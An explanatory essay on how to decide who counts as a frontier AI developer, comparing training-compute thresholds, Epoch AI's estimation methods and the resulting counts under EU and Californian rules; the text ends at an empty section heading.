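# How to decide who counts as a frontier AI developer

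## What has to be settled before anyone is counted

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the most advanced level of its time. The number of such developers depends heavily on what "near" means. In mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI listed the AI models that, by its estimates, had taken the most computation to train. Twelve developers had a model at or above 10^25 arithmetic operations. Only xAI, with Grok-3, and Anthropic, with Claude Opus 4, had one at or above 10^26, and Epoch AI marked the Anthropic figure as speculative. OpenAI and Google met the lower threshold but not the higher one, partly because Epoch AI had no numerical estimate for several of their newest models, though few people in 2025 would have described either company as off the frontier.

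*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no single agreed definition of "frontier AI". Some definitions use capability relative to the best models, some add severe risk to public safety as a further criterion, and others use training compute. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit cover models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which, taken literally, includes only the developer or developers with the most capable models.

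Many authors name frontier developers without defining the term. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor had requested, gave examples of frontier models from eight developers as of March 2025. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, named models from seven in May 2026. Six developers appear in both lists, Alibaba and Tencent only in the earlier one, and Mistral only in the later one. Neither list comes with a rule precise enough to check, so a reader cannot tell whether the two Chinese companies fell behind and the French one caught up, or whether the authors judged differently.

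### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Most of the explicit rules start from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). This total is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 5,300 chips for ten weeks. Real runs need more chips or more time because chips do not sustain their rated speed.

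Outsiders can often estimate a model's total training compute without seeing the hardware. The usual approximation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training data). For Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP corresponds to roughly 15.6 trillion tokens.

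Figures of this size are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP are one order of magnitude apart. Half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3.2. Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, is about one and two-thirds orders of magnitude above the lower threshold.

Compute became the usual stand-in for capability largely for practical reasons. A developer has to budget for a large training run, so it can estimate the total compute before training starts and knows it before release, when nobody outside has tested the model. Companies that rent out chips can check how much compute a developer used without learning how the model works. Cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold spares small firms. Heim and Koessler put the hardware cost of a 10^25 FLOP run at about $7 million and of a 10^26 FLOP run at about $70 million.

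Using compute to decide who counts as a frontier developer makes sense only if compute affects what models can do. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its compute, release period and developer. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50% to about 69%. They attribute 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, the top scorer at the end of the period, to compute.

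Across all 809 models, though, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. (The 88% figure is a share of one top model's level, so it can't be compared directly with this one.) After allowing for the developer and the release period, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient at turning compute into test performance as models at the 10th. That gap is larger than the tenfold difference between 10^25 and 10^26. Compute is therefore good at separating a huge training run from a modest one but much less good at ranking serious contenders.

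The link has also weakened since those data end. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had focused on post-training, the further training that follows the main run on text. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning (training by reward, one form of post-training) and the compute a model uses while answering have both grown in importance relative to the main run. This reopens the question of which compute to count. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the main run, since fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest case they knew of outside robotics. The recitals of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. In 2024 the difference was too small to move many developers across a compute threshold, but with large-scale reinforcement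 learning it can determine whether a developer crosses one. The usual figure also excludes compute for experiments, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

### Four choices

Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as "a simple decision rule": compare a quantity of interest with a set value, and apply more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Setting a threshold therefore requires choosing the quantity and the cut-off. Counting also requires deciding whether to count models or developers, and over what period.

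A threshold can be based on a property of the company (such as its head count), the resources used to build a model (such as training compute), a property of the model (such as a benchmark score), or a measure of impact (such as the number of users). Bommasani and colleagues argue that any workable threshold is a compromise between what policymakers care about and what anyone can measure. Risk is hard to measure and varies continuously, but a threshold has to draw a sharp line at a specific number. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes the same trade-off: training compute can be measured reliably but may be a poor proxy for risk, while usage after release may reflect risk well but be hard to measure.

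Changing the quantity measured changes which developers are counted, as well as how many. Of the eight developers in the California report's examples, three (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent) have no model on Epoch AI's list of twelve.

The exact wording of a cut-off can determine whether a developer counts. Inflection AI reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for its model Inflection-2. On that figure, a threshold of "at least 10^25" would include the company, but the EU's wording, "greater than", would exclude it. Cut-offs also change over time, and a change can alter a chart of "frontier models" even when the underlying data stay the same. In April 2025 Epoch AI defined frontier models as those in the top five by training compute at the time of their release, but its *Data on AI Models* (2025) now uses the top ten.

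Cut-offs come in several forms. A fixed threshold stays at the same number of FLOP however large models become. A relative threshold moves with the leader, and might include any model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. A rank rule includes a set number of models, such as the ten largest, however close the eleventh is. A time-lag window includes a developer if its best model is no more than, say, twelve months behind the leader's.

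It also has to be settled whether to count models or developers, because the number of models can rise for years without any new developer. Three companies produced 19 of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list (eight from OpenAI, six from Google and five from Anthropic).

Counting models requires a rule for what counts as one model. The forecast in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts distinct training runs, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. Epoch AI's list of large models likewise leaves out fine-tuned variants of Llama 3.1-405B. Yet the list has separate rows for GPT-4o and o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on something at least as capable as GPT-4o. If the base was GPT-4o itself, counting by training run would merge the two rows. When a model family comes in several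 sizes, Epoch AI normally records the version with the most compute and adds others only if they are notable. Counting developers instead of models avoids most of these problems, which is one reason to prefer it.

The count also depends on where one developer ends and another begins. SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*), and five months later the AI business took the name SpaceXAI (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). The Grok models continue under the new name (Free Press Journal, 2026, *Elon Musk's xAI Rebrands To SpaceXAI, Unveils New Logo*). These changes should leave the count the same, because a rocket company that was not a frontier developer bought one that was. Removing xAI without adding SpaceXAI would make the count one too low, and listing both would make it one too high.

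The merger causes more trouble for rules based on company size. Before February 2026, xAI's revenue and staff were those of an AI company that also owned a social network. Since then, they have been part of a group that also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. Bommasani and colleagues had warned in general terms that measures of a whole business may not separate out the part that works on AI. A merger of two frontier developers would be harder still to handle, because the count would fall by one even though both research teams, and perhaps both families of models, carried on.

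The last choice is the period the count covers. A cumulative count includes every developer that has ever met the rule, while a current count includes only those that meet it with a recent model, such as one from the past twelve months. Inflection AI's latest model on Epoch AI's list, Inflection-2.5, dates from March 2024, so by mid-2025 the company was in the cumulative count but not the current one.

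A cumulative count of frontier developers cannot fall, because no developer ever leaves it. If the threshold is also fixed, it gets cheaper to reach every year, and "the number of frontier developers is growing" becomes close to a truism. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years, and that the compute used in notable training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. A developer that keeps up with that fourfold growth moves from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about 20 months.

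### What the count is for

Economists and competition authorities want to know how many independent rivals can offer a model close to the best. A current count suits this purpose, with developers under common ownership counted as one and the cut-off set relative to the leader. A company whose only large model is two years old puts little pressure on rivals' prices, even if that model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

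Legislators who set the scope of a rule need a definition that lets a company tell in advance whether the rule covers it. Under a relative threshold or a time-lag window, that depends on what the company's competitors release. A fixed compute threshold gives a clear answer before training begins, but it becomes outdated. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the EU's threshold reflects the technology of 2023, and that observers in April 2026 expected tens of models to pass it within months, while the European Commission had not committed to an update.

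Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to start from the purpose of the rule. An exemption to protect start-ups can use head count or revenue, a rule against misuse can use tests of the dangerous capability, and a rule about disruption to society can use the number of users. They also advise considering when the chosen quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. On verification, they cite an earlier AI policy in New York that let companies judge for themselves whether they were in scope. This led to "null compliance", where a company's silence could mean either that it was exempt or that it was ignoring the rule.

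They also caution against general measures of company size. DeepSeek built influential models as a small entity, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could all look small by head count, while a giant in another industry would qualify even if it were only trying out AI. They do not want compute used alone either. Like Heim and Koessler, they think it works best as an easy first filter that picks out candidates for closer examination. Such a filter should err towards including too many candidates, which is sensible for a regulator but makes it a bad way to measure how concentrated an industry is.

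Agencies that plan oversight need to know how much work is coming. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Counting models is right for staffing because evaluators have to test each one separately. A competition authority would count Anthropic, which has five models on the 2025 list, as one company.

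## Training compute above 10^25 FLOP

The 10^25 FLOP threshold comes from the EU's AI Act, which puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the version consolidated to 27 July 2026, still presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, when its cumulative training compute exceeds that threshold.

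A provider whose model is above the threshold can contest its presumed classification with evidence about the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold as hardware and algorithms improve.

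Once a model meets the threshold, or its provider expects it to, the provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission (PPC Land, *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*). The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that these duties also apply to providers of open-source models above the threshold. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million since 2 August 2026.

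Someone who uses 10^25 FLOP only to count developers can't correct the result through appeals or designations, so the count is only as accurate as the compute estimates it uses. Epoch AI has the largest public collection of these estimates.

### Where Epoch AI looked

For its mid-2025 list, Epoch AI searched recent releases from leading developers, the top of benchmark leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share model weights. It checked recent releases from seven companies it knew had enough chips to train at this scale: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, NVIDIA and ByteDance. All except Microsoft made the list, so access to chips alone does not get a company counted.

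Epoch AI checked the other developers in its database more briefly, and used model scores to look for lesser-known ones. A model became a candidate if it scored at least as well as the weakest of three models already known to be at or above the threshold (the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra). For Chinese models, Epoch AI also used Chinese leaderboards and set a lower bar, examining any model that outscored models just under 10^25 FLOP. Its example of a model just under the threshold was Yi-Lightning, from the start-up 01.AI, but a later Epoch AI table puts Yi-Lightning at only 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the bar may have been lower than intended.

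Video generators have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, whose reported compute is slightly under 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 did better than Movie Gen in user preference tests, and both companies had plenty of chips, so Epoch AI put both models on the list. It found no image, audio, biology or game-playing models trained with this much compute.

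Searching by score works well for capable models, but it can miss a large model that performs badly or that nobody outside the company has tested. For *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) searched news and websites in 15 languages other than English, and found many unfamiliar models through the Chinese search engine Baidu. Their threshold was much lower, at 10^23 FLOP, but both searches can miss large models that developers never announce, and Rahman, Owen and You did not know how many developers had trained one. A secret model would make the count of developers too low if it belonged to a company or government agency that has announced nothing, but not if it belonged to OpenAI, which is already on the list.

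### Estimating compute from disclosed details

When a developer publishes its training compute, Epoch AI records that figure, as it did for Inflection-2 (1.0 × 10^25 FLOP). Otherwise, the preferred method, set out in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, is to count the operations. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, so the usual formula for training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

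For mixture-of-experts models, the formula should count only the "active" parameters, which are the ones a given token passes through. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Whether several Chinese developers exceed the threshold depends on this adjustment.

If the parameters or the data are unknown, Epoch AI can estimate compute from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chip's rated speed, and the share of that speed that the chips achieved in practice. Its example is OpenAI's image model ImageGPT, which took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on one Nvidia V100 chip. A V100 is rated at 125 trillion operations per second. If it achieved 30% of that, the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Large training runs typically achieve 30–50%, and at 50% the total would be 1.35 × 10^22. Epoch AI prefers to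 count operations from the parameters and data because that avoids guessing the percentage.

Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from cost. For Mistral Large, it divided the known training cost by the price that the cloud company Scaleway charged for chips. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had only comments from Anthropic suggesting a cost of "a few tens of millions of dollars", which it converted into a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The whole range is above the threshold, so even this imprecise cost figure is enough to classify the model.

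Epoch AI attaches a confidence label to every estimate. In its database, "Confident" means the true value should be within a factor of 3 of the estimate 90% of the time, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. The mid-2025 list uses slightly different labels ("high-precision", "low-precision" and "speculative") that appear to mean the same. Assigning the labels takes some judgement. The GPT-4 estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, for example, relies on secondhand reports about chips and training time. Epoch AI's documentation uses it as an example of a speculative estimate, but its label in the list is "low-precision".

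### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

For many commercial models, outsiders don't know the parameter count, the training data or the hardware, so Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then reads off the compute that would normally produce the commercial model's score. The final estimate is the median across all available benchmarks.

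As training methods improve, models need less compute to reach the same score, so including inefficient models would make the curves misleading. Epoch AI therefore fitted them only to models at least as compute-efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It did not use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, whose scores depend partly on the extra compute they use while answering.

Epoch AI tested the method's accuracy by holding out models with known compute, fitting the curves without them, and comparing the estimates with the true figures. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0.

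Suppose the method estimates a model's training compute at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the error is of average size, the true figure is either about 6.8 × 10^24 or about 3.3 × 10^25. If the estimate is off by a factor of 5, the true figure is either 3.0 × 10^24 or 7.5 × 10^25. The model is below the threshold if the estimate is too high by a factor of more than 1.5. The model has roughly a 70% chance of being above 10^25 FLOP if errors are equally likely in either direction, follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and are smaller than a factor of 5 in 95% of cases.

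In one hold-out test, the method estimated that Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. Alibaba might well have become the thirteenth developer on the list if it had kept the model's size and data secret.

The tests also suggest that the estimates tend to be too high. Of the seven individual results that Epoch AI published, five were too high and two too low. The estimate for one Llama 3 model was 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, when the true figure was 6.3 × 10^24. The two test models closest below the threshold both had estimates above it, while no model above the threshold had an estimate below it. Seven results, four of them from the Llama 3 family, are too few to establish a pattern. But if newer models need less compute for the same score, curves fitted to older models will overestimate the newer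 models' compute. Epoch AI gave this reason for not estimating a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro.

This treats open and secretive developers differently. The method overestimated DeepSeek-V2's training compute by a factor of 4.6, and it would probably do worse on DeepSeek-V3. That model took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train but scores higher on Epoch AI's combined capability scale than Llama 3.1-405B, which took more than eleven times as much. DeepSeek is not on the list because it published enough for Epoch AI to count the operations, but an equally efficient company that published nothing could have been listed.

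Epoch AI advises excluding these inferred compute figures from any study of how compute relates to benchmark scores, because they were estimated from those scores. The same problem affects the count, since for a model with an inferred figure, the compute threshold is in practice a benchmark threshold converted into FLOP.

### From 33 models to twelve developers

The 33 models on the list come from twelve developers. The table gives each developer's largest training compute estimate, excluding speculative figures, to show how firm that developer's place on the list is.

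| Developer | Models listed | Of which speculative | Largest estimate not marked speculative (FLOP) | Basis of that estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 4 | GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Google | 6 | 4 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10^25 | Hardware and benchmark scores |
| Anthropic | 5 | 2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Meta | 2 | 0 | Llama 4 Behemoth, 5.2 × 10^25 | Parameters and data (still in training) |
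| xAI | 2 | 0 | Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26 | Hardware, time and company statements |
| Zhipu | 2 | 0 | GLM-4-Plus, 3.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Mistral | 2 | 0 | Mistral Large 2, 2.1 × 10^25 | Earlier model, hardware and benchmark scores |
| Inflection | 2 | 0 | Inflection-2, 1.0 × 10^25 | Company's own figure |
| ByteDance | 1 | 0 | Doubao-pro, 2.5 × 10^25 | Parameters and data |
| NVIDIA | 1 | 0 | Nemotron-4 340B, 1.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and data |
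| Huawei | 1 | 0 | Pangu Ultra, 1.1 × 10^25 | Parameters and data |
| Aramco | 1 | 0 | Metabrain, 1.1 × 10^25 | Parameters and data |

Ten of the 33 entries are speculative, and all ten belong to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Most of them have no numerical compute estimate. Epoch AI included o1, for instance, because of its probable base model and OpenAI's large supply of chips. Removing all ten would leave 23 models but still twelve developers, because each of the three companies has other models on the list. Three of the ten are the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3, so excluding video generators as not "general-purpose" would not change the number of developers either.

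No developer is placed above 10^25 FLOP solely by inference from benchmark scores. Zhipu's largest figure is inferred this way, but Epoch AI also has a high-precision estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for Zhipu's GLM-4, based on its parameter count and training data. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a cost-based estimate.

The count of developers is less certain at the bottom of the table, where the estimates are well documented but very close to the threshold. Inflection, Huawei and Aramco are all within about 10% of it. The estimate for Aramco's Metabrain is low-precision. If that means a tenfold margin in either direction, the chance that Metabrain is above 10^25 FLOP is barely above 50%. Huawei's chance is slightly higher. Every other developer has at least one model at 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP or more.

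Moving the threshold changes the list considerably. Doubling it to 2 × 10^25 FLOP would shrink the list from 12 developers to eight, removing NVIDIA, Inflection, Huawei and Aramco, and raising it to 3 × 10^25 would leave six. Halving it to 5 × 10^24 would have expanded the list to at least 14, adding Alibaba, with Qwen-2.5 72B, and Amazon, whose Nova Pro has a speculative estimate of 6.0 × 10^24 in Epoch AI's later table.

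Epoch AI also found 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out. Some had estimates whose margin of error reached 10^25 FLOP. Others had too little information for an estimate, but ranked high on a leaderboard or came from a developer with a lot of resources. If all 22 were above the threshold, the list would grow to 55 models. The number of developers would grow by less, because some of the 22 come from companies already on the list. Epoch AI names only two of them, the video generators Kling and Seedance. Seedance comes from ByteDance, which is already on the list, while Kling comes from Kuaishou, which would be a thirteenth developer. It is unclear how many developers the other 20 could add, but twelve looks more like the low end of the plausible range than the middle, unless several borderline developers already on the list turn out to be below the threshold.

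### Who gets in

Inflection is the most doubtful member if the aim is to count companies that compete at the frontier, because it has stopped competing there but a cumulative count keeps it on the list permanently. The company said that its second model on the list, Inflection-2.5, used 40% as much compute as GPT-4. Using Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Epoch AI instead gave Inflection-2.5 the same figure as Inflection-2, reasoning that it did better on many benchmarks and so had probably taken at least as much compute. That is a reasonable guess, though a company can also get better results from less compute.

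Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company, is on the list because of the estimated size of its Metabrain model, with no benchmark score to support its inclusion. Epoch AI puts the cost of training at this scale at tens of millions of dollars, which is a lot for a university or a start-up but not for one of the world's largest oil companies. A compute threshold can identify who has paid for a large training run, but it doesn't measure how good the resulting model is. The EU's rules let a provider raise that question by contesting the presumption, but a plain count has no equivalent step.

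NVIDIA is a similar but less extreme case. Nemotron-4 340B is a large language model with a well-supported training compute estimate, but NVIDIA is mainly a chip company, and this was its only model above the threshold by mid-2025. Whether NVIDIA was a frontier developer depends on whether one model above the threshold is enough.

### Who stays out

The threshold's more serious errors are probably its omissions. Epoch AI's later table, which covers releases up to May 2026, lists three Chinese models well below the threshold: DeepSeek-V3.2 at 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10^24 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 at 4.4 × 10^24. All three scored within about ten points of the leading models of their time on Epoch AI's capability scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. They also scored far higher than Llama 3.1-405B, which is well above the threshold.

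Their low compute comes largely from the mixture-of-experts design. Kimi K2, the model before K2.5, has about a trillion parameters, but only 32 billion are active for any token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to Tramel's *Synthetic pretraining tracker*. Six times 32 billion times 15.5 trillion is 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's figure. Llama 3.1-405B has fewer than half as many parameters and was trained on almost the same amount of text, but it uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, so its training took nearly 13 times as much compute. Counting all of Kimi K2's parameters would give 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP and put Moonshot well over the threshold, but that total would include operations that were never performed.

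Alibaba's Qwen3-235B works the same way. It has 22 billion active parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. This design would suit a developer that wanted to stay below 10^25 FLOP well, although the cost savings are reason enough to use it.

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is on the list of twelve because of GLM-4 and GLM-4-Plus, both from 2024. GLM-4.7, from December 2025, used little more than a third as much training compute as GLM-4. At the end of 2025, a count of developers based only on their current models with published compute estimates would have dropped the company just as its models were getting closer to the leaders.

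There is some doubt about whether these models really belong below the threshold. Epoch AI labels the records for DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 "Likely", which allows for a factor of ten, and all three are within a factor of 2.4 of 10^25 FLOP. By the standard Epoch AI used in 2025, they would join the undecided models. (The label reflects whichever is least certain of a model's compute, parameters and data, so the compute figure may be better than it suggests.)

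DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, is even closer to the threshold. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below 10^25. Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute separately, while the EU counts it towards the total. If DeepSeek used more than about 3% extra compute on fine-tuning, the model could be above the EU's threshold but below Epoch AI's. In a case this close, disclosing the compute settles the question only if everyone agrees on which operations to count.

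### How the count has grown

Developers had announced four of the 33 models by the end of 2023, 23 by the end of 2024 and all 33 by mid-2025. Counting by release date would give 21 for the end of 2024, because OpenAI and Google announced o3 and Gemini 2.0 Pro that December but released them in 2025. The announcement counts fit Epoch AI's summary of roughly two new models a month during 2024.

The number of developers with a model above 10^25 FLOP rose from three at the end of 2023 (OpenAI, Google and Inflection) to eleven at the end of 2024. In the first half of 2025, ten more models passed the threshold, but Huawei was the only new developer. Nearly all the growth by then was coming from companies that already had a model above the threshold, so a count of models would overstate how quickly new developers were joining.

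The newest entries on Epoch AI's list of 33 date from May 2025, so it is badly out of date as a count of models. The later table has compute estimates above 10^25 FLOP for three newer models, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The first two come from companies already counted, but Qwen3-Max would make Alibaba the thirteenth developer. Its estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP is speculative, with a margin of error of a factor of 31, so the true figure could be anywhere from 4.8 × 10^23 to 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Alibaba probably belongs on the list by now, but this estimate is weak evidence for that.

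The same table gives no compute figure for Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.5. It also gives none for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini 1.5 Pro, although the 2025 list included estimates for all three, inferred from benchmark scores. Counting only models with a published estimate would therefore miss the current models of the best-known developers, and more models have gone without estimates as companies disclose less about training.

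A cumulative count of companies above a fixed compute threshold can fall only if estimates are revised or withdrawn, because companies that stop training models are still counted.

Nine of the twelve developers announced a model above the threshold in the twelve months to the end of June 2025. A current count based on that period would exclude Inflection and Aramco, whose last qualifying models date from March 2024, and NVIDIA, which released Nemotron-4 340B in June 2024, about two weeks before the period began.

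Counting only recent models removes companies that have stopped training models this large, but it does not make the threshold harder to reach. In March 2023, 10^25 FLOP was about half the estimated compute of GPT-4, the largest known training run at the time. By February 2025, it was about 2% of the estimate for Grok-3.

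## Training compute above 10^26 FLOP

Raising the threshold tenfold cuts the mid-2025 count from twelve developers to two, xAI and Anthropic. OpenAI, Google and Meta drop out along with the smaller companies. The higher threshold matters mainly in the United States, where California's SB 53 combines it with a revenue test.

With so few developers left, the exact threshold matters a great deal. On Epoch AI's 2025 list, a threshold of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would cover five developers (xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta), and one of 2 × 10^26 would cover only xAI. Eight of the 33 models on the list, all eight from OpenAI or Google, have no numerical estimate of training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them passed 10^26.

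### Two developers, but not the same two

Epoch AI has since changed several of its estimates. The table compares the mid-2025 figures with the later ones. The last column gives each model's score on Epoch AI's capability scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130.

| Model | Release | Mid-2025 list (FLOP) | Later table (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139.2 |
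| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 137.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | No figure | 143.4 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Not yet released | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Not yet released | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 |

In the later figures, there are still two developers above 10^26 FLOP, xAI and OpenAI. OpenAI replaced Anthropic because Epoch AI changed its figures for two models already on the 2025 list. It raised its figure for GPT-4.5 about sixfold and no longer gives one for Claude Opus 4. Grok 4 is the only new model above the threshold, and xAI was already in the count.

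From the start, Anthropic was about as likely to fall below the threshold as above it. Epoch AI estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had taken 1–4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and reasoned that Opus 4, a larger model, had almost certainly taken more. It put Opus 4 at 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a range whose midpoint on a logarithmic scale is exactly 10^26. Epoch AI also suggested that Opus 4 might be comparable in scale to "next-generation" models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, but its estimates for those two then differed by a factor of seven, with one on each side of the threshold.

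The first GPT-4.5 estimate was based on benchmark scores, and the sixfold revision is larger than that method's usual error. A likely reason is that GPT-4.5 scored poorly for its size. The method assumes that a model used its compute efficiently, so it underestimates the compute of any model that didn't. According to the Epoch AI table, the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 came within a point of GPT-4.5 on the ECI with less than 1% of the compute. The published tests of the method also included no model near this scale, since the largest used only about a tenth of the compute now estimated for GPT-4.5.

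The new figures are also uncertain. Epoch AI labels its estimates for GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 "Likely" (within a factor of ten) and those for Grok 4 and GPT-5 "Speculative" (within a factor of 31). If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of being above 10^26 is about 83% for GPT-4.5, 81% for Grok 3, 78% for Grok 4 and 42% for GPT-5. OpenAI and xAI each have two models that could qualify them, so the case for including each company is somewhat stronger than any single estimate suggests.

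### A leader below the threshold

GPT-5 had the highest ECI score of any model in the table when OpenAI released it in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which scored 2.6 points lower, took nearly eight times as much training compute. The confidence intervals of the two scores overlap, so GPT-5's lead is uncertain, but Grok 4 clearly got no large advantage from the extra compute.

OpenAI had practical reasons for keeping GPT-5's training run small. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier GPT generation had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and at that pace GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that such a run would take at least 200,000 of them. It would probably have occupied around half the company's chips for three months,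 when OpenAI also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Further training of a smaller model gave comparable improvements for much less compute, and OpenAI was under pressure to release something better that summer.

OpenAI therefore qualifies only through GPT-4.5, an older and weaker model. A current count with a twelve-month window would have dropped OpenAI at the end of February 2026. Less than a week later, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, which had the highest ECI score in the table up to that point. xAI's last qualifying model, Grok 4, dates from July 2025, so on the figures in this table the current count falls to zero in July 2026.

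There is a good chance that Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is too low and that the model took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Anthropic has since provided firmer evidence that frontier models can stay below the threshold. On 4 December 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some far less. He said these included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. He credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress.

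McCandlish concluded that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone could miss some strong models. Anthropic called that figure a starting point when it backed SB 53, but since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for regulating large developers. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. He acknowledged that he can't see rivals' data, so the comparison is weak evidence. The statement about Anthropic's own models is much stronger evidence, although the company did not say which models were below the threshold.

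Better algorithms also change the level of capability that the threshold corresponds to. Epoch AI cites estimates that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given result by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year. At those rates, a result that took 10^26 FLOP in early 2025 would have taken between 1.9 × 10^25 and 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP a year later. Developers cross a fixed threshold as their budgets grow, but an efficient developer can improve its models for some time without crossing it.

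### Which operations belong in the total

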